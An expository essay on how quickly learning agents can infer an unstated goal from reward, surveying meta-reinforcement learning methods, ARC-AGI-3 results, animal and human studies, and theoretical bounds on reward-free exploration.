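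Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on bandit problems, where each of several levers gives a reward with its own unknown probability. With 50 levers and 10 pulls, RL² earned an average reward of 6.8, compared with 6.5 for a near-optimal expert-designed method. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² earned 439 and the expert-designed method earned 464. The same network matched the expert-designed method when the researchers trained it to imitate that method, so it was capable of the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not produced it.

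RL² also had to find a hidden target in small mazes, using only what it could see from inside the maze. It took 52 steps on average to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second. It was faster the second time because it usually remembered where the target was, though sometimes it forgot and searched again.

VariBAD explicitly represents the agent's beliefs about its task, which RL² leaves implicit in the network's memory. An encoder network takes the agent's experience so far and outputs a probability distribution over a short vector m, which stands for the task. A decoder network uses m to predict states and rewards from the whole episode, including future ones. Training the two together forces m to capture whatever distinguishes one task from another. The policy takes the current state and the distribution over m as inputs, so it can act differently when the agent is uncertain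 about the task. The agent needs the decoder only during training.

VariBAD's search of the 25-cell grid was close to Bayes-optimal, and its decoder predicted no reward in cells the agent had already visited. Zintgraf and colleagues also tested simulated walking bodies that had to work out, for instance, whether to run forwards or backwards. VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while a method similar to posterior sampling did well only from the third episode.

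Both methods assume that the task stays the same until the agent's memory is cleared. If the dispatcher changes the reward partway through, VariBAD's encoder has to fit the old and new rewards with a single m, which it never had to do in training. Clearing the memory would remove the old evidence, but someone would have to tell the system that the reward had changed, which is a small step towards stating the new goal.

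### The Adaptive Agent

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team used meta-reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. They trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. They drew a pool of 25 billion tasks and trained the agent for 100 billion steps, concentrating on tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. AdA had 353 million parameters and used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, as its memory. A plain recurrent network of the same size did not adapt well in this world.

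Each attempt at a task lasted between 10 and 40 seconds. AdA trained with up to six attempts per task and kept its memory between them. On 1,000 new tasks, more attempts improved its performance in over 80% of cases, and it kept improving with up to 13 attempts. On 30 other hand-designed tasks, its scores rose from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players' scores.

AdA received a coded description of its goal as an input, so it did not have to infer the goal from reward alone. It mainly had to discover how the world worked. In many tasks, hidden rules determined what happened when two objects touched. The right pair might turn into the object AdA needed, while a wrong pair might disappear and make the task impossible until the next attempt. AdA therefore shows how quickly an agent can learn unfamiliar dynamics through trial and error, but it is weaker evidence about inferring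 goals.

### Language models that see their own rewards

In-context reinforcement learning is this kind of adaptation in a model with fixed weights, whose input includes its past attempts and rewards. Some of these models are transformers trained specifically for control. *Vintix II* (2026) tested one on 46 new tasks in ten domains. With a few expert demonstrations in its context, the model reached 78% to 102% of the expert's performance in four of the domains. But a demonstration shows the agent what to do, so these scores do not measure how well it can infer a goal from reward.

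Researchers disagree about whether ordinary language models can work out the goal from reward without special training. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that these models can. They gave a model a task, scored its answer, and asked again with all the earlier answers and scores in the prompt. They also told it either to try something new or to build on its best answers. Performance improved over the rounds in arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments, and it fell when they removed the rewards.

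Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the role of reward more directly. They put the same five earlier attempts in the prompt each time and changed only the scores attached to them. They tried this with 60 programming problems and six models, which makes 360 combinations:

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| No improvement over answering without earlier attempts | 213 |
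| Improvement, but flipped or random scores worked at least as well as true ones | 133 |
| Improvement, and true scores worked better than both | 14 |

In a separate experiment where attempts accumulated over many rounds, one of the models improved almost as much with flipped scores as with true ones, including in the simulated science experiments that Song and colleagues also used. Kwon and colleagues found that the models mostly imitate what they are shown. Showing a model its earlier programs raised the rate at which it wrote one of them again from 16% to 34%, and the scores only slightly affected which ones it repeated.

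This control is stronger than removing the rewards, and it matters for retargeting because flipping the scores amounts to reversing the goal. But the prompt still described the original problem in words, so a model that kept writing correct programs when bad ones scored high was following the stated goal, which is usually what a user would want. Neither paper tests whether a model can infer a goal from reward alone. Kwon and colleagues also used six small or mid-range models, and stronger ones may behave differently.

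Training can improve how a language model learns from its attempts. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, with three attempts at each puzzle and a reward for every success. They then tested the models on two games not used in training, mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. A model with 14 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and did much better than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. As with AdA, the models mostly had to discover hidden facts, such as the layout of a maze, while the aim of the game stayed the same.

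### Only as broad as the training tasks

Meta-training makes inference fast by narrowing the range of hypotheses. If all the courier robot's training tasks used the 16 rooms on one floor, it could learn to find the right room in at most 16 visits instead of 1,024. But if the dispatcher then chose a room on another floor, a perfect Bayesian agent with that prior would never find it, because the prior gives that room a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

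Real networks only approximate this, and they sometimes handle tasks somewhat outside their training. When Duan and colleagues moved RL² from small mazes to larger ones, it still found the target in about 97% of first episodes. But it was worse at using what it had learned, as its second route was no longer than its first in 71% of large mazes, compared with 92% of small ones. AdA failed a task that people could solve. The task required using one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in AdA's training. Zintgraf and colleagues expect that on unfamiliar tasks, VariBAD's encoder will make wrong inferences and its policy will not respond to them properly. Either may need more training.

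Pretrained agents that accept a whole reward function can instead fail when the environment's layout varies. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, compared meta-reinforcement learning with a behavioural foundation model that used a recent method to estimate its task embedding z from rewards it collected itself. They tested both in a grid where each cell had its own reward and the cells could be rearranged. Meta-reinforcement learning overfitted when trained on only a few reward functions. The behavioural foundation model could handle new reward functions in one fixed arrangement but failed with several arrangements, the same problem that Bobrin and colleagues had found.

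Their combined agent, MetaBFM, first infers the environment's dynamics from its recent experience. It then chooses actions that score highly on a weighted sum of two values:

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{SF}} + \alpha\,Q_R$$

Q_SF is the value according to successor features and the current z. Q_R comes from ordinary training on a mixture of two rewards, one from the task and one for exploring, and β is the share that comes from the task. Both α and β are inputs to the policy, so an operator can change them after training:

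| α | β | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Follows reward as a meta-reinforcement learner |
| 1 | 0 | Explores |
| 0 | 0 | Estimates z from the rewards and uses the matching policy |

Grigsby and colleagues trained MetaBFM on 10,000 variations of a simulated walking body, with a reward only for walking forwards. For that reward, the reward-following mode did about as well as standard meta-reinforcement learning, and estimating z did noticeably worse. Estimating z did better when they rewarded walking backwards, crouching, or walking in a crouch. MetaBFM continued to improve for many episodes in that mode, while standard meta-reinforcement learning did not respond to the new rewards. In another test, with target positions from a region excluded from training, this improvement took more than 20 episodes, although the agent had trained with only three episodes per task. The operator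 has to choose the mode, which requires some idea of whether the new goal resembles those used in training.

MetaBFM also failed in both modes on five robot-arm tasks that it had not trained on. The researchers then tried an easier change in the same environments. They rewarded the arm for reaching a hidden position that it had already visited while exploring, so the new reward called for familiar movements. Over repeated attempts, the agent improved when it estimated z but stayed close to chance in the reward-following mode.

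## Comparing agents that are told the goal with agents that must find it

To measure how much harder a task is when an agent must find the goal, an experimenter could run one trained agent twice on the same objective with its weights fixed, once with the goal supplied and once without. Few experiments come close to this, but *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) does, using pretrained agents in simulated bodies. Results for language models on unfamiliar games, and for people and monkeys in the laboratory, are more striking but harder to interpret, because the conditions being compared differ in more than whether the goal was supplied.

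### One pretrained agent, two ways to get its task

Rupf and colleagues use a forward-backward model, which turns a reward function into a 50-entry task embedding z and follows the matching policy. They trained it on 10 million recorded steps without rewards, then ran the same networks in two ways. The told agent receives 50,000 states from the training records, each with its reward, and computes z by least squares before it moves. The inferring agent receives nothing in advance and uses a method called OpTI-BFM to revise z as it gets a reward after each step.

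"Told" is slightly inexact, because the told agent receives a large set of examples rather than a rule. But it has all of its evidence before it has to act.

The inferring agent keeps a least-squares estimate of the embedding, with a small penalty λ on large weights:

$$\hat z = V^{-1}\sum_i \phi(s_i)\,r_i, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(s_i)\,\phi(s_i)^\top$$

The matrix V is a record of which features the agent has met and how often. It determines how far the estimate could be off, which the agent represents as a confidence set:

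$$C = \{\,z : (z-\hat z)^\top V (z-\hat z) \le \beta^2\,\}$$

This is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate. It is narrow in directions the agent has tested many times and wide in the others, and β sets its overall size. With a suitable β, the true embedding is very likely to lie inside it.

The agent then has to choose a policy, and it does so optimistically. For each candidate z, it computes the highest return that the policy for z could earn if the true embedding were anywhere in the confidence set, and it follows the candidate for which that figure is highest. The figure has a simple form:

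$$\psi(s,z)\cdot\hat z + \beta\sqrt{\psi(s,z)^\top V^{-1}\psi(s,z)}$$

The first term is the predicted return under the current estimate. The second is a bonus for policies that lead to features the agent has rarely seen.

Suppose the courier's building has an east wing and a west wing, with one feature to mark each, and every trip is a single step into one of them. Let λ and β both be 1. The robot has gone east eight times for a total reward of 4 and has never gone west, so V has the entry 9 for east and 1 for west:

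| Wing | Estimated reward | Bonus | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 4/9 = 0.44 | 1/√9 = 0.33 | 0.78 |
| West | 0 | 1/√1 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

The robot goes west, although it estimates a higher value for east. If the trip earns no reward, the optimistic value of west drops to 0.71 and the robot returns east. If the trip earns a reward of 1, the value rises to 1.21 and the robot goes west again. An optimistic choice therefore either earns reward or lowers that option's optimistic value, so that the robot stops choosing it.

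A real agent cannot check every possible z, so OpTI-BFM draws 128 candidates from the confidence set at each step and takes the best.

### The regret bound and its assumptions

Regret is the return an agent loses by not knowing its task. Here it is the return of the policy for the true embedding minus the agent's actual return, summed over n episodes. Rupf and colleagues prove that expected regret grows no faster than d√n, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of entries in z. The bound on average regret per episode therefore shrinks roughly as d/√n, so running four times as many episodes roughly halves it.

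The number of states does not appear in the bound. When two features, a cosine and a sine, describe the courier's ring of 1,024 rooms, d is 2. The robot then does not have to search room by room, because the reward in any room gives some information about the direction of the target. This works only because the reward is a weighted sum of those two features and so must rise gradually towards the target.

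The proof makes four assumptions:

- The successor features are exact, and each policy is the best one for its own embedding.
- The reward is a weighted sum of the features, plus random noise that averages zero.
- The agent can find the candidate with the highest optimistic value exactly.
- The features and the true embedding have a limited size.

It also covers only a version of the agent that picks one z at the start of each episode. The version in the main experiments picks a new z at every step and learns faster.

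Trained networks break the first assumption, and most rewards break the second at least slightly. For these cases, Rupf and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Its extra terms grow at least in proportion to the number of episodes, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss will approach zero. This is consistent with the least-squares failures that Tu and colleagues found. If the features cannot express a reward, observing more rewards may not lead the agent to the right policy.

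### Episodes and labels needed

The main tests used three simulated bodies, called Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, with four reward functions each. The inferring agent matched the told agent on all 12 tasks within five episodes of 1,000 steps:

| | Told agent | Inferring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward labels before acting | 50,000 | 0 |
| Reward labels while acting | 0 | up to about 5,000 |
| Episodes needed to match the told agent | none | up to 5 |
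| Computation per step | 0.8 ms | 3.6 ms |

This comparison is unusually well controlled because the networks, bodies and reward functions are the same and only the source of z differs. The agent that had to infer the task performed poorly for a few episodes and needed some extra computation, but it used a tenth as many labels.

That ratio probably overstates the inferring agent's efficiency. The figure of 50,000 is customary, and the told agent might have needed far fewer. In a separate test, Rupf and colleagues gave OpTI-BFM some labelled states before its first episode, and its initial performance on Cheetah rose quickly as they added more. They also tried three settings of β for each body and reported the one with the highest total return. The count of 5,000 leaves out the rewards used to make that choice.

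The choice of what to try also matters. Rupf and colleagues inferred embeddings from different records of experience, and the records that OpTI-BFM collected led to better policies than those from an agent that followed random embeddings. In another variant, the agent asks for a label only when the answer would shrink the confidence set by more than a fixed amount. On the easier tasks, this variant performed as well with less than a tenth of the labels, but with a stricter threshold it took more episodes to request the same number of labels. Someone who can easily run more trials but has difficulty getting labels would prefer a strict threshold.

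Many of the rewards for walking and running vary with speed, so a single step can be informative. In a maze from the OGBench benchmark, which is closer to the second courier's problem, a four-legged robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the goal cell and nothing elsewhere. The researchers enlarged the rewarded area to fill the cell because reaching the exact goal was too hard for an agent that was still learning its task. OpTI-BFM came close to the success rate of the agent that was told the goal within a few episodes, but in one task it explored the whole maze before it settled on the goal.

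Rupf and colleagues also changed the reward while the agent was running. Walker had to match a target speed, which stayed fixed at first and then gradually rose or fell during a single episode of 30,000 steps. When the agent weighted all past rewards equally, it struggled to follow the new target because thousands of old rewards still supported the old one. It did better when the weight of each past reward was multiplied by a factor ρ at every step. With ρ = 0.999, a reward from 1,000 steps ago counts for 37% as much as a new one. But an agent that forgets too fast never becomes certain enough, and it can settle on an inferior policy. Giving the agent a new embedding from outside would have avoided this trade-off, since it would not have needed the old rewards.

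### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player is not told the aim, the rules or the controls. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player can use up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell, and nothing moves between turns. Each game has several levels, which end when the player meets their winning conditions. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The set has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

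Language models receive the same short prompt for every game, which includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." They therefore have a goal input, but its content never changes. This is close to Legg and Hutter's arrangement, where every agent has the same narrow goal of collecting reward and the environment determines what that requires.

The score depends on the number of actions, in keeping with the foundation's view that intelligence is efficiency. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is:

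$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An agent that needs fewer actions than the person gets a small amount of extra credit, up to a cap. Later levels carry more weight, and the total is an average over games. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time without lowering its score.

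Both numbers include the actions used to find out what to do. Suppose a person needs 20 actions for a level and an agent needs 40, including 10 to discover what counts as winning. The agent scores 25%. If someone told it the goal, it would need 30 actions and score 44%. But the actual score reflects only the total of 40, so it doesn't show how many actions the agent used to discover the goal. The agent may have used the other 10 extra actions to learn the controls, learn the rules or correct bad plans.

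### From 0.26% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 0.26% for frontier AI and 100% for humans. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished, so the human figure does not mean that everybody succeeds. The best of the four models in the launch paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

By July, the best official ARC-AGI-3 score for an OpenAI model was GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78%. OpenAI objected to the test set-up, which discards a model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only its written replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) kept the reasoning and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past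 the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, accepted general settings of this kind as fair, as long as they are open to all users and were not developed for the benchmark.

ARC Prize now reports both set-ups. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other two rows from a report on the results of 4 December by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

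| Model | Released | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in the standard set-up, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* page gives one score per model without naming the set-up. Its scores for GPT-6.2 (100.00%) and Gemini 4 Argon (97.46%) match those for preserved reasoning, and it lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

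The difference between the two set-ups is the best-controlled result here, because both use the same model and games. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. An agent that must work out its goal and the rules has to keep track of what it has tried and what happened, so it does worse when it loses part of that record. A goal stated in the prompt would remain there on the next turn, but the agent would still have to remember the rules it had discovered.

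GPT-6 Astra also needed little experience. In its maximum-effort run, which scored 98.6% with reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, but the testers paid people for attending and for each game they finished, so people had little reason to stop and think to save moves.

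The agent used fewer actions, but its computation was expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while a person's attempt at a game cost about $13 before bonuses.

### The missing condition

ARC-AGI-3 has no condition in which the player is told the goal in advance, so it cannot measure how much of the difficulty comes from finding the goal. A tester could easily add one by replacing the sentence about winning with the actual winning condition, leaving the rules and controls unexplained, and counting the actions again. The difference between the two counts would be the number of extra actions needed to find the goal in that game.

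The variations that researchers have published change something other than whether the agent is told the goal. The launch paper describes a set-up from Duke University that researchers built with knowledge of a few public games, and which supplied a strategy rather than a goal. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without this set-up and 97.1% with it, but 0% either way on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, instead had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan inside it. Their best result was 99% on the public games, again without a stated goal. This shows that models could find the goals with the right support, but not how much sooner they would have finished if they had been told the goals. The score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used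 a second model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

The rise in scores during 2026 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Models released months apart differ in memory, planning and training, all of which affect the score. According to the launch paper, developers had probably trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC tests, perhaps unintentionally. The private games make such training harder, but a model that has practised on many small puzzle games would still be better at guessing what winning usually looks like.

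People use such guesses. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud while they played the public games, and collected 144 successful attempts. One player identified a green endpoint as the goal several moves before reaching it, so the appearance of the screen provided some of the information an instruction would have given. Such foresight was uncommon. In 1,425 cases, the researchers could date both when a player understood a game mechanism and when the player first saw it operate. Understanding came first in only 57 of them, or 4%. For five combinations of language model and supporting software, the share was between 7% and 11%.

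Analogies with other games appeared in 26% of the human attempts and 22% of the successful model attempts. These analogies could mislead, as when one person mistook an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games and dropped the idea after the object did not behave like one. An accurate statement of the goal would prevent some mistaken analogies, but not mistakes about how an object works. The study could not separate the effects of these two kinds of mistake because no person or model was told the goal.

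### People who follow instructions and monkeys that learn from reward

People can perform a new task correctly as soon as someone explains it, an ability psychologists call rapid instructed task learning. Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2013) review the research in *Rapid Instructed Task Learning* and point out that nearly every study of human cognition relies on this ability, because experimenters begin by telling people what to do.

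In one series of experiments by Cole and others, 12 rules combine into 64 tasks. Each task has one rule about what to judge, one about how to compare two words, and one about which finger to use. For example, a volunteer might have to press with the left index finger if both words name something sweet or neither does. Volunteers first practise four tasks that together contain all 12 rules. They can then do most of the other 60 accurately from the first attempt, with only a short instruction for each. In this respect they resemble a goal-conditioned policy that has practised some goals and is then given a new goal that combines familiar parts.

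Monkeys often need months of training to switch between even two rules of this sort, while people who are told the rule need seconds. This gap can't be attributed solely to the difference between reward and instruction, because the species differ in many other ways. The human volunteers have years of practice in using language and following directions. The monkeys have to learn about the screen, the response and the timing as well as the rule, and they spend most of those months learning things the volunteers already know.

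A classic experiment separates some of the difficulties of having to find the goal. In *The Formation of Learning Sets*, Harlow (1949) gave eight monkeys a long series of problems. In each problem, the monkey chose repeatedly between two objects, and food was always under the same one. The first choice had to be a guess, so the second showed what the monkey had learned from it. Harlow ran the first 32 problems for 50 trials each and the next 200 for six trials each, a total of 2,800 trials. In the early problems, the monkeys' second choice was only a little better than chance. Late in the series, it was right about 97% of the time.

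Harlow then moved the food to the other object partway through each problem, retargeting the monkeys by changing the reward. The monkeys needed extensive training, but they then usually switched after a single unrewarded choice, the minimum possible when reward is the only signal.

People can also work out a goal without being told it, so the two conditions can be compared within one species. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only whether each choice was right. The examiner changes the rule without warning. If each card distinguishes all three rules, a perfect reasoner who expects such changes learns of the change by making one error, then guesses between the two remaining rules. This reasoner makes 1.5 errors per change on average, while a person told the new rule would make none.

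These differences are small because there are few candidates to choose from. Harlow's monkeys had two objects, and the card sorter has three rules to consider. Cole's volunteers could switch to any of 60 unpractised tasks after one instruction, whereas a volunteer with only rewards to go on would usually need several trials to find out which task the experimenter had chosen.

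## How much retargeting costs in information, trials and training

An agent with only two or three possible goals can find the new one after an error or two, but a courier robot with 1,024 rooms to try may need hundreds of visits, depending on how much it learns from each one. A full comparison also has to include how much preparation the robot needed beforehand.

### One room in 1,024

Naming one of 1,024 equally likely rooms takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ possibilities. The dispatcher supplies all ten bits by typing the room's number, so the robot with the keypad needs no trips to find its destination.

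The robot without a keypad, which gets a reward only in the right room, can do no better than try the rooms in some order without repeating any. The right room is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the average number of visits, including the successful one, is:

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 1{,}024}{1{,}024} = \frac{1{,}024 + 1}{2} = 512.5$$

A robot that doesn't know the goal has changed, and so drives to its old room first, needs 513 visits on average. At two minutes a trip, that is about 17 hours of driving.

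The same search appears in information theory as a game in which a player looks for a submarine hidden in one square of a grid. Course slides from the University of Liège use it to measure the information in each guess. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. On the robot's first visit, a reward of 1 would carry 10 bits, but its probability is only 1 in 1,024. A reward of 0 is almost certain and carries about 0.0014 bits. The average is:

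$$\frac{1}{1{,}024}(10) + \frac{1{,}023}{1{,}024}(0.0014) \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

Misses become more informative as the number of remaining rooms falls, but only slowly. After 512 misses, 512 rooms remain, so the robot has gained exactly one bit. As *Using Information Entropy To Make Choices / Choose Experiments* (2025) points out, each miss supplies a fraction of the bits and the hit supplies all the rest. If the robot finds the room on visit k, the total is:

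$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\log_2\frac{1{,}025-i}{1{,}024-i} + \log_2(1{,}025-k) = \log_2 1{,}024 = 10$$

Both robots therefore end up with the same 10 bits, but the one learning from reward needs hundreds of trips to collect what the other gets in a single message.

### More informative rewards

A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches that limit only when both outcomes are equally likely. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) applies this limit to language models trained by reinforcement learning. The text of a model's attempts contains a lot of information, but without the rewards none of it helps the model improve at the task.

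The courier's reward carries far less information than the limit because the robot can nearly always predict it. Suppose the building still gives a reward of 1 in the right room, but also gives 0.1 in every room with a lower number. If the robot enters room 512 and receives 0.1, the right room has a higher number, and if it receives 0, the right room has a lower one. The robot can at least halve the candidates each time by entering the middle room of those that remain. Ten visits are enough to identify the room, though it may need an eleventh to deliver there. The right room still gives the highest reward, so the robot has the same goal as before and finds the room about 50 times faster.

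Noise reduces the advantage. If the reward wrongly indicated higher or lower on 20% of visits, each visit would provide at most about 0.28 bits, and the robot would need at least about 35 visits to identify the room with near certainty.

The robot may need even fewer visits if the reward can take many values. If the reward is a noiseless weighted sum of d known features, r = z·φ(s), then d labels are enough to find the weights, as long as the feature vectors are linearly independent, because each label gives one equation in the d unknown weights. For the ring of rooms described earlier, the features are the cosine and sine of the room's angle, so d is 2. The reward at 0° is cos θ_g and the reward at 90° is sin θ_g, where θ_g is the target's angle. If the robot receives −0.71 and 0.71, the target is at 135°, or 384 rooms around the ring. Visiting two opposite rooms would not work, because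 the second reward would always be the negative of the first.

The original reward, given in only one room, is also a weighted sum of features, but it needs 1,024 of them, one for each room. Linear algebra therefore doesn't reduce the number of rooms the agent has to check. The regret bound for OpTI-BFM, the method that infers a task embedding while acting, depends on d for a similar reason, although it allows for noise.

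Feedback in words can carry more information than a yes-or-no reward. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse an agent that has to find a hidden sequence of L steps, with c possibilities for each. They measure difficulty by the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier ones can still leave the reward for the next uncertain. With four turnings at each of five junctions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible routes, as many as there are rooms:

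| Feedback after a wrong route | Growth in difficulty | Most attempts needed for 1,024 routes |
|---|---|---|
| The route is wrong | $c^L$ | 1,024 |
| Which turning was the first mistake | $cL$ | 16 |
| The correct turning at the first mistake | $L$ | 6 |
| The whole correct route | constant | 2 |

The last column counts attempts directly, including the successful one. Xu and colleagues also show that feedback is never harder to learn from than reward if it distinguishes between hypotheses as well as reward does. But they assume the agent can already check whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback. An agent that has not learned to read can't do this with a written correction, so it gains nothing from one.

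The reward therefore affects how much longer it takes to find a goal than to be given one. For the same target room, the difference can be 512.5 visits, 10 visits or 2.

### Exploring without a goal

Both couriers started with a complete map, but most agents have to learn how their environment works, possibly before anyone has chosen a goal. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in the environment and records what happens, but receives no rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a complete reward function and has to compute a good policy from its records without acting again.

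The results use these symbols:

- S is the number of states.
- A is the number of actions.
- H is the number of steps in an episode. The reward for each step is between 0 and 1, so the total is at most H.
- ε is how far the policy's expected total reward may fall below the best possible.
- N is the number of tasks.

The formulas below give the number of exploration episodes needed. They all leave out constant factors and most logarithms, so they show how that number grows but not how many episodes a particular robot would need.

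Jin and colleagues' algorithm first learns to reach each state. For every state and time step, it runs an ordinary learning algorithm with an artificial reward for being in that state at that time. It then picks at random among the resulting policies to collect data, and uses the data to estimate each transition's probability. States that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability hardly affect the value of any policy. Once the agent is given a reward function, it plans with the estimated probabilities.

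Exploring without knowing the reward takes at most H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, and Jin and colleagues prove that at least H²S²A/ε² are necessary. An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only about H²SA/ε², so not knowing the goal during exploration adds a factor of S to the number of episodes needed. But the same data then work for any number of reward functions, even if an adversary chooses them.

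The extra factor arises because the agent must prepare for every possible reward function. With one known goal, it needs to estimate only one number for each action, how good the next state will be on average. Without a goal, it needs an accurate probability for each of the S possible next states, because a later reward function could depend on any combination of them.

### Complete reward functions and sampled rewards

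Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that never receives the reward function. After exploring, it gets a reward for each recorded step, and that reward may be partly random. Each of N tasks has its own set of rewards for those same steps.

Their algorithm, UCBZero, explores as if every real reward were 0, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried in a given state. They compare three settings:

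| What the agent receives | Number of tasks | Enough episodes | Necessary episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task during exploration | 1 | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Complete reward functions after exploration | N | $\log(N)\,H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | no bound given |
| Complete reward functions after exploration | any number | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ |
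| Sampled rewards after exploration | N | $\log(N)\,H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $\log(N)\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Sampled rewards after exploration | any number | no finite number | no finite number |

Preparing for 1,000 tasks takes UCBZero little more exploration than preparing for one, because its full bound adds log N to another logarithm that is present even for one task. If the standard algorithm on which UCBZero is based were run separately for each task, 1,000 tasks would take 1,000 times as many episodes as one.

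Sampled rewards require some growth with N because chance can make a bad action look good. Suppose an action pays either 0 or 1 at random, and the agent estimates its average reward from n samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the estimate is wrong by more than 0.1 with a probability of at most 2e^(−0.02n). With N tasks, the chance that at least one estimate is that far wrong is at most N times as large. To keep it below 5%, it is enough to have:

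$$n \ge 50\,\ln(40N)$$

This gives 185 samples for one task, 530 for 1,000 tasks and 876 for a million. The number grows without limit as N does, so no finite amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth. In their example, the agent already knows the environment's dynamics, and its actions don't affect where it goes next. It only has to learn which action is slightly more likely to give a reward, but the number of episodes it needs must still grow with log N.

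An agent with the complete reward function does not have to estimate rewards, so its only errors are in the transition probabilities, which are the same for every task. It can also treat nearly identical reward functions as one, because a good policy for one is good for the others. If M levels of reward are enough for each state, action and time step, there are at most M^(HSA) different tasks to prepare for. The logarithm of that number is HSA·log M, which is large but finite. An agent that receives only sampled rewards cannot group tasks this way, because two tasks with the same reward function can still produce different samples. If the rewards had no noise, one label for each state, action and time step would be enough to determine the function, and the difference between having the function and having samples would largely disappear.

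For a single task, an agent given the reward function has little advantage over one that only gets samples from it. If transitions and rewards don't vary over time, an environment with 1,024 states and 4 actions has about 4.2 million transition probabilities but only 4,096 average rewards. Jin and colleagues add that an agent has to try every relevant action many times to learn the transitions, and those trials are enough to learn the rewards too. With N tasks, the agent has 4,096N average rewards to estimate, so at 1,024 tasks there are as many average rewards as transition probabilities.

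These bounds apply to the number of episodes, not the number of labels. In the sampled setting, every recorded step needs a label for every task, so a million steps and 1,000 tasks would require a billion labels. If people had to supply them, labelling could easily take more effort than exploration.

### Newer bounds

In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of episodes needed to prepare for several goals to H³SA/ε², provided the number of reward functions is at most polynomial in S, A and H. Learning one known task takes the same number of episodes in environments whose dynamics can change from step to step. For arbitrarily many reward functions, their algorithm needs H³S²A/ε² episodes. Li and colleagues call the first setting "reward-agnostic", but the agent still receives complete reward functions after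 it explores, so their result does not remove the log N that sampled rewards require.

Ridel and Cohen proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (February 2026) that H³S²A/ε² episodes are also necessary if the agent has to be ready for every reward function. In such environments, full generality therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by S, apart from logarithms.

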